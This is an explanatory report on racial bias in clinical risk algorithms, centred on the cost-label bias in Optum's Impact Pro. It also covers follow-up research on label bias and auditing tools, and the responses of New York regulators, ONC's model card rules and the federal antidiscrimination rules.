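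Leaving race out can also be harmful when records are incomplete. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a risk score that uses family history, which is less complete for Black participants. A version without race underestimated their risk. Adding race improved calibration and raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. The Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Need score also leaves out race. According to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, an unpublished analysis suggests that it may overlook Black veterans at high risk of dying within a year. The score for that outcome relies heavily on age, and Black veterans die younger.

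The study's detailed results come from one hospital, and neither its sample nor the algorithm maker's includes uninsured people, whose access to care may differ even more. Later research does not entirely fill this gap. To protect patients' privacy, Obermeyer and colleagues released synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistics of the real ones. Researchers can use these data to learn more about how the bias works, but not to test whether it occurs elsewhere.

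### When extra information makes predictions worse

Developers often give a model all the data they have, assuming that unhelpful data won't affect its predictions. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved that this can make the predictions worse when the label is a biased proxy.

Suppose a model already uses some information X, such as diagnoses, and a developer considers adding Z, such as past spending. Let D be the amount by which Z shifts a patient's prediction, and Y the true outcome, such as illness. A rearrangement of their theorem gives the effect of adding Z on the mean squared error:

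Change in error = E[D²] − 2E[Cov(D, Y | X)]

The first term can't be negative, because any shift adds error unless it moves predictions towards the truth. The second term measures how closely the shifts follow the true outcome among patients with the same X. If the shifts are unrelated to that outcome or go in the opposite direction, Z makes predictions of it worse, even if it improves predictions of the proxy. For example, low past spending may correctly predict low future spending without indicating that a patient is healthy.

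Zanger-Tishler and his co-authors illustrate the point with policing. If two people have the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But adding the neighbourhood to a model that predicts arrests will raise that person's score.

They then trained two models on the synthetic hospital data to predict future cost. One used 150 predictors, including race, other demographics and past spending. The other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year. Dropping the other predictors is therefore a partial remedy for a developer who has only cost as a label, but it is hard to know which ones to drop. The researchers could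 check their choice against records of illness, but a developer without such records has to rely on assumptions.

### Finding a bad label

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to spot a suspect label before building a full model. The tool, AEquity, trains a small neural network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and estimates how many records the network needs to learn each group. If that number differs between high-risk Black and high-risk White patients, the label may be selecting different kinds of people in each group.

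The researchers tested it on 1,024 patients from the hospital cost example. With total cost as the label, the two high-risk groups differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one required about 1.4 times as many records as the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was not statistically significant. Models for all of these labels predict about equally well, so a developer who compared only their accuracy would have missed the problem.

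AEquity is useful as an early warning, but it measures how hard a group's records are for a model to learn, not how ill the group's members are. It also can't identify the cause of a difference between groups. This trial was easy in one respect, because the researchers already knew which label was biased.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, examined where the commercial score goes wrong. They used the synthetic data to convert the score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions a patient would have. The average prediction, 1.35 conditions, was close to the observed average of 1.36. They then used an algorithm to sort patients into five groups by medical history. The prediction was too low by 0.78 conditions for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up about a third of the sample. It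 was too high in the four healthier groups, by between 0.19 and 0.72 conditions.

The underrated group contained 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the White patients'. This difference explains part of the racial gap, because the score underrated that group regardless of race. But within the group, the score still underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. Training a model on chronic conditions eliminated most of the overall gap, leaving 0.13 conditions. The researchers' own cost-based model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which checking only for racial bias would not have revealed.

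### Audits of other risk scores

Other hospital tools also predict how much care people use. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) reviewed four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They warned that readmission is a poor stand-in for need, because it also depends on insurance, access and willingness to seek care. None of the validation studies they found compared the models' performance for Black and White patients.

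UC Davis Health made such a comparison for its own care management model, which predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 114,311 patients. Relative to White patients, the model underestimated the risk of a hospital stay for Black, Hispanic, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and multiracial patients. Among the patients it flagged, 33.5% of Black patients and 20.1% of White patients had an unplanned stay within a year. But among patients who had such a stay, the model had flagged 51.1% of Black patients and 39.2% of White patients. Black patients had unplanned stays about twice as often as White patients, and when rates differ this much, fairness measures can conflict.

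Modenesi and colleagues note that their audit, which checks predictions against a recorded outcome, can't reveal bias in that outcome. If a patient needs hospital care but never gets it, a low prediction will look correct in the UC Davis data.

An audit can also find little racial difference in a tool that predicts poorly. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* tested a score that predicts missed appointments among 92,457 primary care patients. The score performed similarly for Hispanic, Black and White patients. But when comparing a patient who missed an appointment with one who attended, it ranked the first as higher risk only 58% of the time, while guessing would achieve 50%.

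In intensive care, risk scores can make the opposite error. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* describes an earlier study of 166,751 patients in which three severity scores overestimated the risk of death for Black and Hispanic patients. That can hurt them if a hospital short of beds or ventilators gives priority to people who are more likely to survive. Modenesi and colleagues also audited one of the three scores, APACHE IVa. It predicted 11.0% mortality when actual mortality was 8.1%, but they detected no difference in its error between Black and White patients. They had enough data to compare the races in only two groups of similar patients, so a difference could still exist in the others.

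## What did regulators, companies and health systems do with the findings?

The *Science* article on the health algorithm did not name the company that made the algorithm, but New York State's regulators named it in a letter they wrote the day the article appeared. The algorithm was part of Impact Pro, a product of Optum. Optum belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest health insurer in the United States.

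### New York's letter and the company's reply

Linda Lacewell, head of New York's Department of Financial Services, and Howard Zucker, the state's health commissioner, wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reports that they told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. They relied on the study to argue that a program based on past spending favours white patients because those patients have had better access to care.

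The regulators also called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Under this legal theory, called disparate impact, a practice can be illegal because it affects racial groups unequally, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The theory suits an algorithm that did not use race as an input, because the regulators would not have to prove that anyone at Optum wanted to disadvantage Black patients.

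UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that "the cost model within Impact Pro was highly predictive of cost", as its designers intended. This was true but didn't answer the regulators' complaint, which was about health needs. The score underrated those needs because it predicted cost accurately.

The company added that Impact Pro uses more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care, which doctors can then close. That could help patients whose doctors look at the gaps. But at the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified on the score alone, and doctors' reviews did little to change the share of Black patients who enrolled.

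News coverage of the letter also repeated the researchers' figure of an 84% reduction in bias. That figure came from an experiment with a different label, so it isn't evidence that Optum changed the product it was selling. The letter only opened an investigation, so it doesn't establish that UnitedHealth broke the law.

The researchers explained that hospitals were adopting programs like Impact Pro to handle new contracts with insurers, under which they bore some of the financial risk of patients' care. A hospital with such a contract can lose money when its patients cost more than expected, so a forecast of costs is useful to it even if the forecast is a poor guide to illness.

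The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has a copy of the paper by Obermeyer and colleagues on its website among the materials for its 2020 research conference, PrivacyCon. The agency therefore knew of the study, but companies aren't obliged to act on a conference paper.

New York's financial regulator addressed biased algorithms again in July 2024, with a memo telling insurers to check that outside data and AI systems don't discriminate unfairly, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. If a system affects one group disproportionately, the insurer must look for a less biased alternative. The memo covers underwriting and pricing, which determine who can buy insurance and at what price, so it wouldn't apply to a score for choosing care management patients. But a similar search for alternatives to Impact Pro's scoring could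 have turned up a label based on chronic conditions.

### Disclosure by software developers

Two federal rules later set requirements for medical algorithms in general. Neither the study nor cost labels appear in the disclosure items or duties described below, and the timing of the rules isn't enough to show that the study led to them.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised the first rule, known as HTI-1, in late 2023. ONC is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and runs the certification programme for electronic health record software. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls HTI-1 the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified record software.

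HTI-1 requires developers to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool in their certified software, in what is often called a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of these facts, including the tool's output, its intended use, the data used to train and test it, and whether it uses particular demographic data. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply. They also have to manage their tools' risks.

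A good model card could have exposed the problem with Impact Pro. If the card had listed the output as "predicted medical spending next year" and the intended use as "finding patients with complex health needs", a careful reader would have asked whether spending is a fair measure of need. A card that listed the output only as "risk score" would have given the reader no reason to ask. The accuracy figures could even have been reassuring, because the algorithm predicted spending well for both races.

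The rule also covers only tools that developers offer with certified record software, so a hospital that bought a separate program to analyse insurance claims might never see a card for it.

ONC has now decided to drop these requirements. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and give health care providers more choice. ONC had proposed to eliminate 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to the California Attorney General's Office (2026), which wrote to ONC about the model cards in February. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule eliminates only 14. ONC gave up many of its proposals but kept those to drop the model cards and the risk management duty.

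The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. As of early December, the disclosure requirements are still law.

ONC's main argument for the removal is that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that most public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. The commenters have the better argument for a problem like the cost label, because a nurse can't change what a score predicts, but a purchasing committee can choose a different score.

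### The federal discrimination rule

ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools are outside the FDA's review of medical devices. For those tools, the antidiscrimination rule is the main remaining federal safeguard.

That rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. HHS issued the current version in 2024. It defines a "patient care decision support tool" as anything, automated or not, that a health care organisation uses to support clinical decisions (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024). HHS counts risk assessment and eligibility tools among them, according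 to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, so the rule should cover a care management score.

The rule sets a general ban on discriminating through these tools and two duties that organisations had to meet by 1 May 2025. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" a patient's race, sex, age or another protected trait (CustomsMobile, 2024). They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each of those tools.

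Impact Pro's algorithm left out race but used age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify it and then deal with the risk of discrimination from its use. Read literally, this requirement includes racial discrimination, even though age and sex were the inputs that brought the tool under review. A thorough hospital might then find the bias by comparing how ill Black and White patients were at the same score.

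But that would be partly luck, because the duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, and the fault in this one was in what it predicted. If Optum removed age and sex from the inputs, neither duty would apply to the algorithm, even though it still predicted cost. Only the general ban would still apply. A less thorough hospital might check only whether the score treated men and women fairly.

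If HHS finds discrimination, it can order an organisation to take remedial action for people who would have been in a programme had the discrimination not occurred. In a case like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a hospital might have to review its records, rank past patients by how ill they were, and offer help to those the cost score had excluded.

The rule's duties on decision tools remain in force. After Tennessee and other states sued, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025. HHS (2026) confirmed in a June notice that the other provisions still apply.

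Another change could weaken the rule in practice. In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced that it was ending liability for disparate impact under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains that the old regulations had covered conduct with either a discriminatory purpose or a discriminatory effect. HHS did not invite public comment, and the change took effect immediately.

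The July rule changes the regulations under Title VI, from which Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination. A hospital could now argue that an unintended racial gap violates neither law. If the argument succeeds, it would be most useful in a case like Impact Pro's, where the study found a harmful effect and no evidence of intent. New York's claim did not depend on the federal standard, and the Section 1557 rule leaves in place any state laws that give patients more protection.

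### What this leaves to hospitals

HTI-1 had supported the other federal rule by making many developers disclose their use of demographic data. Hospitals need to know a tool's inputs to tell whether it uses age, sex or race. From 28 December, they will have to ask for that information themselves.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write all 31 disclosures into their purchase contracts and to demand them again whenever the developer updates the model. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) gives health system leaders similar advice, with sample contract clauses and a pre-purchase checklist. These recommendations are not evidence of how many hospitals follow them.

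Hospitals hold patients' medical records, which gives them one advantage over developers in looking for a bad label. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by linking scores to diagnoses and laboratory results, and a developer with only insurance claims couldn't do all of this. But the study's sample included more than 6,000 Black patients. A small hospital may have too few Black patients to tell a real gap from chance, and may have no statisticians to look for one. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and for those that serve many poor patients.

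Hospitals can also record how often staff overrule a tool. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare trial in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians reversed more than half of the cases that the AI did not approve. These figures don't concern race, but human review made almost no difference in the 2019 study, and the contrast shows why a hospital shouldn't assume it knows how much effect review will have.

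### Race in clinical formulas

While regulators were dealing with algorithms like Impact Pro, many doctors were campaigning to take race out of medical formulas. The two issues have different causes and remedies, but people often treat them as one because in both cases the software could make Black patients look healthier than they were.

The best-known formula estimates kidney function from a patient's blood test, age and sex. The 2009 version also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the United States, patients can generally start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. A patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would qualify, but if the patient was Black, the adjustment would raise the estimate to 20.9, and they could not start until the disease got worse. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the practice delayed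 Black patients' access to transplants for years.

A 2021 version of the equation leaves race out, but health systems have adopted it unevenly, according to McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026). A Philadelphia-area coalition that includes Penn Medicine and Jefferson Health has agreed to phase out race adjustments in tools for lung, kidney and obstetric care, according to *Health system coalition ends use of race-based algorithms* in Becker's Hospital Review. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions doing the same.

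Deleting race from the kidney equation removes the adjustment, but the same change wouldn't fix Impact Pro, whose algorithm had no race variable. A hospital could keep every promise the Philadelphia coalition made and still choose patients for care management by their predicted cost.

The Section 1557 rule fits the kidney problem much better than the cost problem. A hospital that searches its tools for inputs that measure race will immediately find the old kidney equation, but the same search would miss the cost algorithm because race is not one of its inputs.

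Removing race from a model isn't always fairer, as the risk score based on family history showed. Runquist's recommendations include criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry.

### The 2017 paper

Caliskan and colleagues gave regulators less to act on because they tested a public set of word vectors and did not identify particular people whom a company's product had harmed. The paper's influence is easiest to trace in research, where others adapted its method and word lists to test newer language models.

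The Section 1557 rule could still apply to the kind of bias found in the 2017 study. The rule's definition of a decision tool is broad enough to include a chatbot that helps a hospital decide which patients to treat first. If a patient's record states their race, the hospital would have good reason to treat the chatbot as a tool with an input that measures race. The rule's application is less clear if the record omits race but includes the patient's name. Names alone carried racial associations in the word vectors studied in 2017, but a hospital might reasonably doubt that a name "measures" race in the sense the rule requires.
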